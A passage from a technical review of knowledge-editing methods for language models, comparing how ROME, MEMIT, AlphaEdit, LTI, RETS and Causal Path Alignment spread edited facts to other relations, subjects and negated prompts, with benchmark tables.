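That would require very different keys. Suppose that in the numerical example the mother-tongue wording gives the key (2.2, 0.9) and the favourite-dish wording gives (1.8, 1.1). The size of the change depends on each key's overlap with (2, 2), so the edit adds (0, 6.2) to the value in the mother-tongue sentence and (0, 5.8) to the value in the dish sentence. Both sentences receive nearly the full edit. The edit would leave the value in the dish sentence unchanged only if that sentence's key had no overlap with (2, 2), as is the case for (1, −1).

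Real keys seem to vary little with the relation. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make two edits in GPT-J and compared the keys. When both facts concerned the same subject, the keys' cosine similarity was close to 1, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction, and the first edit's success rate was much lower than when the facts concerned different subjects. The same interference appeared in sequences of edits with ROME and with PMET, a related method. CounterFact rarely reveals this problem because it averages only 1.1 records per subject, compared with 4.9 in the test set that Duan and colleagues built.

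*Relation Also Knows* has less direct evidence from a variant of causal tracing. The researchers added noise to the words for the relation, rather than to the subject's name as Meng and colleagues had, and then restored outputs inside the network one at a time. Restoring them at the last token of the relation recovered an average of 2.23 percentage points of the right answer's probability in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J. At the last token of the subject, the figure was 0.04 in both models. In Llama 2 the effects were tiny at both tokens, at 0.06 and 0.01 points. These figures measure what helps the model answer, not how much the key changes, but they suggest that the end of the name carries very little information about the relation, even when the relation comes first.

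### Why protecting other keys does not protect the subject's other facts

Adding Darrieux's other facts to the set that AlphaEdit protects would block the edit if those facts use the key k. Protecting them requires W′k = Wk, while the edit requires W′k = v*, and both can hold only if the edit changes nothing. AlphaEdit's projection would give Pk = 0 and remove the update for her name.

If the keys differ only slightly, a matrix can meet both requirements, but only with a very large change. In the numerical example, suppose the edit must send (2, 1) to (2, 7) but leave the output for (2, 1.1) unchanged. The keys differ by only 0.1 in the second coordinate, while their outputs must differ by about 6. The new matrix must therefore multiply small differences in that direction by about 60, which would badly disturb the outputs for other inputs.

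If the edit stays at the end of the subject's name, the practical way to protect the subject's other facts is to choose a better target vector. The alternative is to move the edit. *Relation Also Knows* did this on GPT-J, placing the edit at the last token of the relation, in a later layer than ROME uses. All the edits below aim at one new output and reach an efficacy of at least 99.6 per cent.

| Edit on GPT-J | Paraphrase success | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
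|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| Capped fine-tuning | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| ROME, at the end of the subject | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| Edit at the end of the relation | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |

(Relation specificity starts at 100 because the researchers built that test from the unedited model's own top answers.)

ROME kept most answers about other subjects but lost about half of the edited subject's other facts. When the edit was moved to the relation, most of the subject's other facts survived, but the model gave the new answer for other subjects too. In the Darrieux case, it would describe many other people as native English speakers. Each edit was optimized for a single output, so that objective can't by itself explain which shortcut appears. The site of the edit seems to determine whether it follows the name or the relation, although the change of layer may also have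 played a part.

The fine-tuning row needs more caution, because some of its apparent precision may come from edits that take effect only on wordings close to the original. Capped fine-tuning preserved 89.1 per cent of the other answers about the subject, but its edits failed on more than half of the reworded prompts.

### Where the analogy with attacks is weak

A limit on size forces an attack to use a shortcut, but it may not force an edit to use one. Turning a photograph of a panda into one of a gibbon takes large changes to the pixels. A cap of 0.007 rules these out, so any attack that succeeds under the cap has to use a shortcut. Liu and colleagues give no comparable reason to think that changing a fact properly takes a larger change to the weights than tying a word to a name. In the numerical example, the target that spares the favourite dish requires a change of exactly the same size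 as the target that doesn't.

The panda attack only needs to fool the classifier on one picture, while an edit also has to work on paraphrases. ROME's edits almost always do, so it is implausible that ROME merely found a quirk in how the model processes one exact sentence. The edit could still have linked the new output to the subject's name.

Research on adversarial attacks also gives a reason to doubt that precision and meaning must conflict. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that standard training does not require a network to resist adversarial examples, so the training procedure has to add that requirement. They trained a network for recognising handwritten digits on both ordinary and adversarial images, weighted equally. Its error rate on adversarial images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. This did not fully solve the problem, because the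 network's average confidence was still 81.4 per cent on the adversarial images it got wrong.

If the analogy with editing holds, an objective with more negative cases might reduce shortcuts while still changing only one fact. *Causal Path Alignment* tries to fix the problem at the step where the editing method searches for the target vector. The argument from attacks therefore supports a criticism of the objective that ROME and its successors use, but it does not establish that every precise edit must ignore meaning.

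This argument also does not prove that existing methods take the shortcut their objective allows. An edited model could satisfy a loose objective in a sensible way, for instance if gradient descent happens to find a vector much like the model's vectors for real English speakers. Only measurements on edited models can show whether the methods take the shortcut.

### Signs that edits do take the shortcut

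Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, edited GPT-J on 1,683 factual statements, one at a time, and tested the model on other relations of the same subject. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, the model tended to complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". With ROME, relation specificity fell from 79.7 to 11.9 per cent, while paraphrase success was 99.6 per cent and subject specificity fell by only 3 points. On the prompts about other relations, the model gave the edit target an average probability of 48.4 per cent and the correct answer 3.3 per cent. MEMIT did slightly better than ROME, with a relation specificity of 17.4 per cent.

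ROME's relation specificity on GPT-J was much higher in *Relation Also Knows*, at 48.5 per cent. The two studies used different prompts, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but both found it when using ROME on GPT-J. In this respect the edits behave as Liu and colleagues predict, with the new object appearing in response to prompts that contain the subject's name but concern a different relation.

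Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause in the later layers, which have to distinguish between different questions about the same subject. They compared attention from the final position to earlier tokens before and after the edit, and found that some attention heads gave far more weight to the last token of the edited subject afterward. On prompts about other relations, the overall shift in attention had a correlation of 0.62 with the probability of the edit target.

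A correlation could mean that both follow from the strength of the edit, so they also ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. They tested it on other relations of the subject, and on a different subject after a sentence stating the edited fact. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0 per cent on one test and by 89.6 per cent on the other. The new value therefore seems to change how later layers process the sentence, as well as giving them new information to select when it is relevant.

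*STEAM* (2025) offers weaker evidence of the same kind. It uses the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The probability of the right answer rose gradually from layer to layer for ordinary facts, but sharply from the middle layers onwards for edited ones. *STEAM* interprets this as a shortcut that bypasses the model's normal reasoning. But editing methods insert a new value in the lower or middle layers and optimise it to produce the target, so one would expect an early, steep rise even from a good edit.

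The importance of excess attention also bears on whether the conflict is intrinsic, and the findings are mixed. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mask over the edited weights reverses 80 per cent of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to train it and more than 70 per cent of other edits. The mask works by removing the excess attention in later layers. Applying it during editing reduced the success rate from 98 to 38 per cent, which suggests that edits of this type depend on excess attention.

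Wang and colleagues, however, added a penalty on excess attention to the search for the target vector, and edit success fell by only 0.19 per cent. The two results are compatible if the usual edits rely on excess attention because their objective does not penalise it, and a search that does penalise it can find a different vector. The problem would then be the missing penalty, not the demand for a precise edit.

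## The view that shortcuts can be removed by changing how the edit is computed

The attention penalty that Wang and colleagues added is one of several repairs to the search for the target vector. Their designers accept that an edit often ties the new answer to the subject's name, but they attribute this to the search. Most of the repairs keep the rest of the method, including where the edit is made and the formula for the new weights.

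### EVOKE: counting edit targets in the wrong place

The problem stood out in questions that take two steps. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, edited GPT-J on statements such as "Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" and then asked questions such as which college Microsoft's founder attended. "Steve Jobs" can't be the answer to that question. The average probability of such edit targets was 0.27 per cent in the unedited model and 41 per cent after ROME edits.

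Zhang and colleagues call this editing overfit, and they built a benchmark named EVOKE to measure it. It contains 1,489 edits, one of which changes where the musician Spike Hughes comes from, from London to Philadelphia. Some prompts check that the edit worked. Four other kinds test the model where "Philadelphia" would be wrong:

- another relation of the same subject, as in "The profession of Spike Hughes is"
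- another subject with the same relation, as in "Max Mosley originates from"
- the same prompt about Mosley, preceded by the sentence "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia"
- a two-step question, about a famous food of the city that Hughes comes from

The names can mislead. Zhang and colleagues call the test about Hughes's profession "subject specificity", but it measures what later papers call relation specificity.

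EVOKE's main measures are these:

- Direct probability (DP) is the average probability of the edit target.
- Correct answer probability (CAP) is the average probability of the right answer.
- The editing overfit score (EOS) is the share of prompts on which the right answer is more probable than the edit target. Despite its name, a higher score is better.

On prompts about the subject's other relations, the results in per cent were:

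| Model | DP | CAP | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 0.6 | 7.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-J after ROME | 54.2 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| GPT-J after MEMIT | 33.5 | 2.9 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 0.7 | 42.4 | 97.4 |
| Llama 2 7B after ROME | 21.8 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B after MEMIT | 39.1 | 8.9 | 23.4 |

The damage is clearer in Llama 2, because GPT-J got few of these answers right even before editing. In Llama 2, a ROME edit to one fact cut the average probability of the subject's other facts by almost two thirds. The test used only 458 prompts, but the effect is far too large to be noise.

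ROME's errors depend on which subject the prompt names. When the prompt named a subject other than the edited one, GPT-J gave the edit target a probability of only 2.5 per cent after a ROME edit, but 56.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran MEMIT on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. On other relations of the edited subject, the models ranked the edit target above the right answer in 70 to 75 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 6 per cent before editing.

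### Ordinary cures for overfitting

If the problem is overfitting, the usual remedies are smaller updates and more data. Zhang and colleagues tried both, with little success. A tight cap on weight changes reduced overfitting in fine-tuned models but also stopped many edits from working on paraphrases. Loosening the cap enough to fix this brought the overfitting back. Editing many facts in one batch made little difference, probably because each fact still had only one example. Spreading the change over more layers helped somewhat but slightly reduced success on paraphrases.

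The experiments with extra data are more informative. Zhang and colleagues added five paraphrases of the new fact to MEMIT's search, and the edited models did worse on every test except paraphrasing. The paraphrases seem to have strengthened the models' tendency to give the new answer regardless of the rest of the sentence. When they instead added five facts about the subject's other relations, the models improved on all four overfitting tests.

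*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* argues that the editing objective lacks negative cases, and adding a few here did weaken the shortcut. Some of the gain was expected because the extra facts had the same form as the prompts that test other relations, but that can't explain the improvement on the other three tests. In practice, the method requires someone to find true facts about every subject before editing it.

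### Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), needs no extra facts. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of an unedited model to use information that appears in its prompt. The researchers put "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" before the edit prompt and record how the unedited model processes the prompt. The search for the target vector then tries to reproduce that processing without the extra sentence. It minimises

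L = λ·L_subject + β·L_output + α·L_new

- L_subject compares the vectors at the last token of the subject in a later layer (layer 15 in GPT-J).
- L_output compares the probabilities that the two runs give to every possible next token.
- L_new is ROME's usual term for the edit target.

In LTI, the search thus has a whole vector to match, taken from a model that uses the fact in the normal way. But LTI makes every comparison on the edit prompt, so the loss still has no term for the subject's other relations.

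The remedy helps but does not solve the problem. On prompts about other relations in GPT-J, adding LTI to ROME cut the probability of the edit target from 54.2 to 10.2 per cent. The right answer was more probable than the target on 28.4 per cent of prompts, up from 6.8 but far below the unedited model's 80.4. Paraphrase success fell by 3 points, to 96.3 per cent. In Llama 2, the average probability of the right answer rose from 15.2 to 18.7 per cent, recovering about an eighth of what the ROME edits had removed.

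In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of LTI at a time. Without L_output, LTI performed much like plain ROME, while without L_subject it did better than ROME but worse than the full version. They suggest that without L_output the search mainly maximises the edit target, so the constraint on the subject's vector has little effect. If so, LTI helps largely because it stops the search from pushing the new answer harder than necessary.

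LTI also depends on the unedited model using the new fact given in the "Imagine" sentence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well in models that are poor at in-context learning or that keep using an old fact despite the prompt.

Wang and colleagues' attention penalty also helps only partly. With ROME, it raised relation specificity from 11.9 to 27.8 per cent in GPT-J and from 29.4 to 47.7 per cent in Llama 3 8B, but the unedited models scored 79.7 and 92.7 per cent.

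### Moving the edit to the relation

RETS, the method in *Relation Also Knows*, moves the edit to the last token of the relation. This alone spread the new answer to other subjects, so the full version adds a constraint meant to preserve the layer's outputs for 20,000 prompts from CounterFact as well as for ordinary Wikipedia keys. It replaces C in ROME's formula with C + K_pK_pᵀ, where K_p is the matrix of keys from the CounterFact prompts.

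In GPT-J, the constraint raised subject specificity from 23.7 to 65.5 per cent, still well below ROME's 79.4. Relation specificity fell from 90.7 to 83.3 per cent and paraphrase success from 82.0 to 74.2.

Fluency, a score based on how varied the word sequences in generated text are, also dropped from 618 to 542, compared with 622 for the unedited model. *Relation Also Knows* attributes the drop to the constraint disturbing other associations in the same matrix. Fluency recovered without the constraint, which supports this explanation.

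The keys help to explain why RETS has trouble with both paraphrases and other subjects. At the end of the relation, keys for different subjects with the same relation had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, compared with only 0.39 for different wordings of the same fact. An edit there has to affect other wordings of the fact without affecting other subjects, even though the other subjects' keys are, on average, more similar to the edited one.

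### The diagnosis in *Causal Path Alignment*

In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu and colleagues return to the end of the subject's name and look for the point at which the relation drops out. Their first experiment measures gradients during the search for the target vector. For each position in the layers above the edit, they calculate how steeply the loss would change if the vector there changed slightly:

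S(h) = ‖∇ₕ L(v)‖₂

The gradients, averaged over 100 edits in GPT-2 XL and in Qwen2.5 7B, were large at the last token of the subject and the last token of the relation. In Qwen2.5, both peaks persisted throughout the 20 steps of the search. Liu and colleagues conclude that the search could lower the loss through either the subject or the relation.

Their second experiment applies causal tracing before and after the edit. The indirect effect (IE) of a feed-forward output is the probability that returns when the researchers restore it in a noisy run. They compare the two models through the logarithm of a ratio:

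RIE = log [ IE of the output on the new object, edited model / IE of the output on the old object, original model ]

Over 100 edits, this ratio rose much more at the end of the subject than at the end of the relation. In the Darrieux case, the largest effect at the subject grew from about 0.2 to about 0.8, while the effect at the relation hardly changed. Liu and colleagues call the result a subject-dominant shortcut and define it as

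P(o* | s, r) ≈ P(o* | s)

Here s is the subject, r is the relation and o* is the edit target. The formula means that once the model has read the subject's name, the relation barely changes the probability of the edit target.

The tracing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect edit would show a large effect at the end of the name. The edit stores its new value there, so restoring the output at that position puts the edit itself back. An edited model also has far more probability to restore, because it usually gives its target nearly 100 per cent, while GPT-2 XL gives true objects about 27 per cent on average.

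The definition describes an extreme that real edits approach but do not reach. When Wang and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J, the edit target had an average probability of 99.4 per cent on the edited prompt and 48.4 per cent on other relations. If the relation made no difference, the two figures would be equal. The shortcut is therefore a matter of degree, and the model's behaviour on other relations is better evidence of it than the size of an internal effect.

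### Anchoring the edit to the relation

The repair, Causal Path Alignment (CPA), splits the search in two. Let h be the vector at the last token of the relation in some layer above the edit. For the mother-tongue prompt, that token is the "is" after Darrieux's name. By the chain rule of probability,

P(o*, h | v) = P(o* | h, v) · P(h | v)

where v is the trial value at the end of the name. Liu and colleagues then require that v influence the answer only through h, which reduces the first factor to P(o* | h). Each factor becomes one phase of the search.

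In the first phase, CPA leaves the name alone and searches for a vector h* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces h:

L₁(h) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P(o* | h, pⱼ) + λ · KL( P(· | h) ‖ P(· | h₀) )

The pⱼ are versions of the edit prompt with different opening passages, and h₀ is the vector before the edit. The KL term keeps h*, the anchor, from changing the model's predictions more than necessary.

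The second phase searches for the value at the name that makes the layers in between produce the anchor:

L₂(v) = ‖F(v, p) − h*‖

F(v, p) is the vector the model computes at the end of the relation when v is in place. ROME's formula then writes the resulting value into the weights as usual. In GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B, the edit is in layer 6 and the anchor is in layer 11.

The two-dimensional example shows how an anchor narrows the choice of a new value. The unedited value for the name was (2, 1), and the later layers produced "English" on the mother-tongue prompt if its two entries added up to at least 9. Suppose those layers first build a vector at the end of the relation that contains the sum and the difference of the entries, which is (3, 1) before the edit. The first phase raises the sum to 9 and leaves the difference at 1 to stay close to the old vector, so the anchor is (9, 1), which only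 the value (5, 4) produces.

On the favourite-dish prompt, the model gives "English" if the second entry is at least 5, so this edit does no harm. That is partly luck, because with a threshold of 4 the same edit would make the model give "English" as her favourite dish, and neither loss contains a term that would prevent this.

CPA also doesn't enforce the independence it assumes. Layers above the anchor can still attend directly to the name, and the new value has changed the vectors there too. The second phase ensures that the route through the relation works, but it doesn't block the direct route.

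### How much the repair improves relation specificity

Liu and colleagues tested CPA on 2,000 edits, one at a time, using the version of CounterFact that includes other relations of the edited subject. Relation specificity, in per cent, was:

| Model | ROME | ROME with LTI | RETS | ROME with CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.7 | 57.2 | 78.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-J | 52.8 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 83.5 |
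| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.7 | 84.6 | 52.9 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.9 | 78.1 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

CPA raised ROME's score by 21 to 31 points and barely changed fluency. Subject specificity rose by 22 points in Qwen2.5 14B and slightly in the other models. On GPT-J, the much simpler LTI scored within a point of CPA. RETS was unreliable across models. In Qwen2.5 7B, it did worse than ROME on relation specificity and kept only 42.7 per cent of the answers about other subjects.

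The change also makes more edits fail. With ROME on Qwen2.5 7B, efficacy fell from 99.8 to 96.2 per cent. When CPA replaced the search in AlphaEdit on the same model, efficacy fell from 100 to 92.0 per cent, while relation specificity rose from 65.0 to 88.9.

A failed edit leaves the subject's other facts unchanged, so failures could inflate relation specificity. But they account for at most about 4 of the 21.5 points gained with ROME, and at most 8 of the 23.9 gained with AlphaEdit.

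The method also has a drawback with paraphrases, which the main comparison leaves out. In a separate test on GPT-J, Liu and colleagues varied the layer of the anchor and found that as relation specificity rose, paraphrase success fell. They chose a layer as a compromise between the two.

On zsRE, whose prompts are questions, CPA did much worse than ROME. Its efficacy in GPT-J was 87.1 per cent, against 99.9 for ROME, and its paraphrase success was 71.0 against 94.2. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the form of the questions. A more specific reason may be causal attention. In "What is the citizenship of Lionel Messi?", the relation comes before the name, so a new value at the name can't affect the vector at "citizenship". The anchor would have to come after the name, where there is only a question mark.

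The ablation compares the full method with each phase alone. An edit that used only the anchor preserved the subject's other facts but spread to other subjects, with subject specificity between about 20 and 35 per cent. With only the second phase, which amounts to ROME's ordinary search, relation specificity dropped to about 46 per cent. The combination therefore beats both an edit at the relation and an ordinary edit at the name. Whether the anchor has to come from the relation is untested, because no version used an intermediate vector taken from somewhere else.

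Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that precision and meaning must conflict. CPA still targets one new answer, edits at the end of the name and uses the same formula for the smallest change, yet the edited model responds much better to the relation. *One Mask to Rule Them All* suggests that reliance on excess attention may be a fundamental limit of ROME and MEMIT, and perhaps of related methods. At least on this measure, using a different target vector relaxed that limit for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

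### Whether the shortcut is gone

Liu and colleagues' figures show that CPA reduces the shortcut, although they describe it as eliminated. The unedited models score 100 on this version of relation specificity, so after CPA the edit target still beats the old answer in 8 to 28 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

The results on EVOKE raise a more serious doubt. *Causal Path Alignment* renames DP "deterioration probability" and doesn't state which EVOKE task its scores come from. ROME's scores nearly match those that Zhang and colleagues obtained on the subject's other relations, so that is probably the task. The table shows each measure with ROME and then with CPA, in per cent:

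| Model | DP | CAP | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39.1 → 5.7 | 2.8 → 2.5 | 21.6 → 36.5 |
| GPT-J | 53.1 → 7.8 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 6.1 → 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.6 → 0.8 | 9.3 → 8.5 | 42.6 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18.1 → 6.9 | 9.4 → 12.7 | 45.3 → 62.8 |

CPA removes most of the edit target's unwanted probability, but little of it goes to the right answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the edit target's probability fell by nearly 16 points, and the right answer's probability also fell slightly. The model stopped giving the new object in the wrong place, but it did not recover the facts about the subject that it could produce before the edit.

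The edit isn't the only cause of the low scores for the right answer, because the unedited models were weak on these prompts too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, unedited GPT-J scored only 7.0 per cent for the right answer and unedited GPT-2 XL 4.9 per cent. But CPA leaves both models at about half those scores or less. Liu and colleagues give no unedited scores for the Qwen models, so the size of the loss there is unknown.

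RETS brought the right answer back to 4.8 per cent in GPT-2 XL, almost the unedited level, and to 14.1 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B, well above CPA's 8.5. In Qwen2.5 14B, it did worse than CPA. The first two results are what one would expect if the damage comes from replacing the value at the name. The model uses that one value for every question about the subject, but CPA checks its effect only in sentences about the edited relation.

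Relation specificity can miss this kind of damage. *Relation Also Knows* describes a ROME edit that changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese. When prompted for his club, GPT-2 XL then produced Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. The measure only checks whether the old answer is more probable than the edit target, so it counts this case as a success as long as "FC Barcelona" is still more probable than "Chinese". The example also fits poorly with the idea that an edit merely attaches a word to a name. The edit seems to have associated Messi with China more broadly, though one selected example can't show how often this happens.

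Scores also depend on the test. With CPA, GPT-J scored 83.5 per cent on relation specificity in CounterFact but only 37.3 per cent on EVOKE's equivalent. The CounterFact version uses answers that the unedited model already ranked first, whereas many of EVOKE's answers were improbable before any edit, so an edit can displace them more easily.

### A simpler explanation: the step size

Some of the benefit of these repairs may be available without extra effort. Ye and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on LTI, argue that the edit data don't determine how a model behaves on other prompts, so this behaviour depends on choices such as the layer, the starting point and the size of each step.

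The learning rate mattered a great deal. ROME, MEMIT and most of their successors use a high rate, 0.5, and rescale the target vector if it grows too long. Ye and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting vectors had lengths well outside the model's normal range, even after rescaling. At a learning rate of 0.01, the vectors looked normal. With only that change, MEMIT outperformed MEMIT with LTI on every measure in the comparison.

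The finding supports the view that the objective permits the shortcut without forcing it, since neither the objective nor where the edit was made had changed. It also makes the more elaborate repairs harder to judge. Liu and colleagues ran CPA and the comparison methods at their standard settings, which for CPA meant a learning rate of 0.5, so those results don't show how much an anchor would add to a search with smaller steps.

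Earlier evidence suggests that tuning is not the full explanation. Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of steps and the weight of the KL term for ROME on GPT-J. At similar levels of edit success, their attention penalty preserved more of the model's other answers than any of these adjustments. The two studies used different models and editing methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. CPA's EVOKE results are also hard to explain if CPA only makes a gentler edit, because a gentler edit should let the right answers return.

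### Limits that a better search does not remove

Causal attention stops words after the name from affecting the key, but removing that restriction doesn't seem to be enough on its own to prevent shortcuts. In masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens, every position can draw on the whole sentence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared them with ordinary models on RippleEdits, a benchmark for the side effects of edits. Relation specificity ranged from 51 to 73 per cent in the diffusion models and from 41 to 65 per cent in the ordinary ones. The ranges overlap, although the scores cover only edits that passed a first check and so come from different sets of facts.

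A model that responds to the relation in a prompt can still ignore other parts of the sentence, such as a negation, and few studies test these repairs on negated prompts. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues tested MEMIT with LTI on negated CounterFact prompts. Llama 3 8B still gave the edit target on 66.9 per cent of them, compared with 69.4 per cent for MEMIT alone. *Causal Path Alignment* and *Relation Also Knows* report no such test.

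There is little reason to expect CPA to do much better. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" are identical through "is", so the model computes the same vector at that word in both, and CPA has trained that vector to lead to "English". The anchor can help the model separate her mother tongue from her favourite dish, but, as with ROME, later layers still have to reverse the answer after "not".

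## Whether an edited model distinguishes a fact from its negation

Negation is a simple way to test whether an edit depends on what a sentence means. If an edit has taught a model that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, the model should output "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and something else after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Liu and colleagues used this test as the main experiment in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* Edited models often failed it, but the researchers did not report how the unedited models handled the same negated prompts, so their figures alone can't show whether editing caused the failures.

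### Four combinations of edit and test

The experiment used two models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEMIT with LTI (which trains the target vector to imitate a model that has the new fact in its prompt). Each run made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The facts came from four datasets: Multi-CounterFact, a version of CounterFact for editing many facts at once; zsRE; MQuAKE, which tests multi-step questions; and Wiki-CounterFact, another collection of changed facts.

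Liu and colleagues put "not" into the edits as well as the tests. A positive edit uses the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", and a negated edit uses "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". The procedure is otherwise the same, so in a negated edit the search looks for a target vector that makes the model output "English" after "is not". Each type of edit then gets a positive and a negated test. For AlphaEdit on Multi-CounterFact with Llama 3, the model gave the edit target in these shares of cases:

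| Edit sentence | Test prompt | Edit target given (%) | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| … is English | … is | 95.6 | yes |
| … is English | … is not | 73.1 | no |
| … is not English | … is not | 96.0 | yes |
| … is not English | … is | 83.0 | no |

Liu and colleagues call the wanted outputs efficacy and the unwanted ones hallucination. They then subtract each hallucination score from each efficacy score and call the result rectified efficacy. For AlphaEdit, the four differences are

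95.6 − 73.1 = 22.5
95.6 − 83.0 = 12.6
96.0 − 73.1 = 22.9
96.0 − 83.0 = 13.0

and their average is 17.8. This equals the mean of the two efficacy scores (95.8) minus the mean of the two hallucination scores (78.05). A model that ignored "not" completely would score 0, and a model that made every edit work and always took account of "not" would score 100.

The other methods scored between 15.8 and 26.1 on the same facts. MEMIT with LTI did best, although when the edit was positive and the test prompt negated, it gave the edit target almost as often as MEMIT alone. For negated edits with positive test prompts, LTI lowered that rate from 81.5 to 75.6 per cent. In Qwen2.5, LTI reduced how often the edit target followed "is not" from 72.2 to 52.2 per cent, but far fewer edits worked, with efficacy on the positive prompt falling from 93.4 to 65.0 per cent. Relative to efficacy, the rate after "is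 not" was slightly higher with LTI (80 per cent) than without it (77 per cent).

### An exception in the results

The summary that Liu and colleagues give is more sweeping than their results. They write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets and that the four combinations differ only marginally. The ranges below cover the nine methods on Llama 3, in per cent:

| Dataset | Positive edit, positive test | Positive edit, negated test | Negated edit, negated test | Negated edit, positive test |
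|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 96.0–97.8 | 75.6–86.4 |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 93.6–95.7 | 81.9–91.9 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 77.2–95.9 | 67.3–81.8 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 59.4–73.8 | 34.2–55.8 |

On Wiki-CounterFact, a positive edit almost never made Llama 3 output the edit target after a negated prompt. Liu and colleagues say that hallucination is usually higher on this dataset than on the others, but the rates were lower for every method. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern, with rates between 2.2 and 14.8 per cent.

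The exception depends on how one counts, however. The table uses exact match, which requires the model's output to be the edit target. Liu and colleagues also report the usual CounterFact measure, which counts a success if the edit target has a lower average loss than the old object. For an answer y made up of m tokens, that loss is

ℓ(y) = −(1/m) Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

By this looser measure, the edit target ranked above the old object after a negated prompt in 76.2 to 81.2 per cent of Wiki-CounterFact cases with Llama 3.

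Both sets of figures can be right, because the looser measure compares only the two candidate words. If the model continues "is not" with "a" or "known", exact match records no hallucination, but the looser measure still records one if "English" is more likely than "French".

Long answers can widen the gap. One Wiki-CounterFact edit sets Carl Sagan's employer to the British Broadcasting Corporation. The looser measure scores each word of an answer given the words before it, and "Broadcasting Corporation" is easy to predict after "British". If "British" has a probability of 0.1 per cent and each of the next two words 99 per cent, the average loss per word is about 2.3, the same as for a one-word answer with a probability of 10 per cent.

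The two measures also give different results on prompts without negation. After editing with EMMET, a relative of ROME that edits in batches, Qwen2.5 output the edit target for only 10.8 per cent of positive Wiki-CounterFact prompts but ranked it above the old object for 62.6 per cent. The wording or length of the answers may therefore partly explain the low exact-match rate after "not". They can't fully explain it in Llama 3, which output the exact target for 65 to 78 per cent of positive prompts after the same edits, so adding "not" greatly changed its output.

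### The problem with the looser measure

The looser measure has a more serious problem on negated prompts. Before the edit, the model gives French as Darrieux's mother tongue. If it handles negation well, it should prefer "English" to "French" after "is not", because "French" would make the sentence false. After a successful edit to "English", it should prefer "French".

A high score after "is not" can therefore have two causes. The model may be repeating its new answer despite the "not", or the edit may have left unchanged a response to the negated prompt that was correct before the edit. In the second case, the model still fails to apply the new fact everywhere, but the name isn't triggering a word regardless of the sentence. Only the unedited model's score on the same prompts could distinguish the two causes.

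Exact match is less open to this confusion, because "English" is only one of many languages that an unedited model could name after "is not". The confusion can still arise, because models often output one answer in a category more than the others after a negation. If that answer is "English", the unedited model may already output it for Darrieux and many other people.

### What unedited models do after "not"

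The most useful substitute for the missing control comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* by Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026). They took questions from six benchmarks and wrote up to four negated versions of each, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated versions. For example, a model that repeated its answer would say "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?"

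Two of the benchmarks test facts about named subjects. PopQA consists of questions, while the RippleEdits prompts are incomplete sentences much like those in the editing experiment, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". The models repeated their original answer in these shares of cases:

| Unedited model | PopQA (%) | RippleEdits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56.7 | 86.5 |
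| Qwen3.5 9B | 44.6 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7 | 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7 | 49.0 |

Llama 3.1, which is most closely related to the model Liu and colleagues edited, did worst of these six models on both benchmarks. It repeated unedited true answers in more than half of the PopQA cases and nearly seven in eight of the RippleEdits cases.

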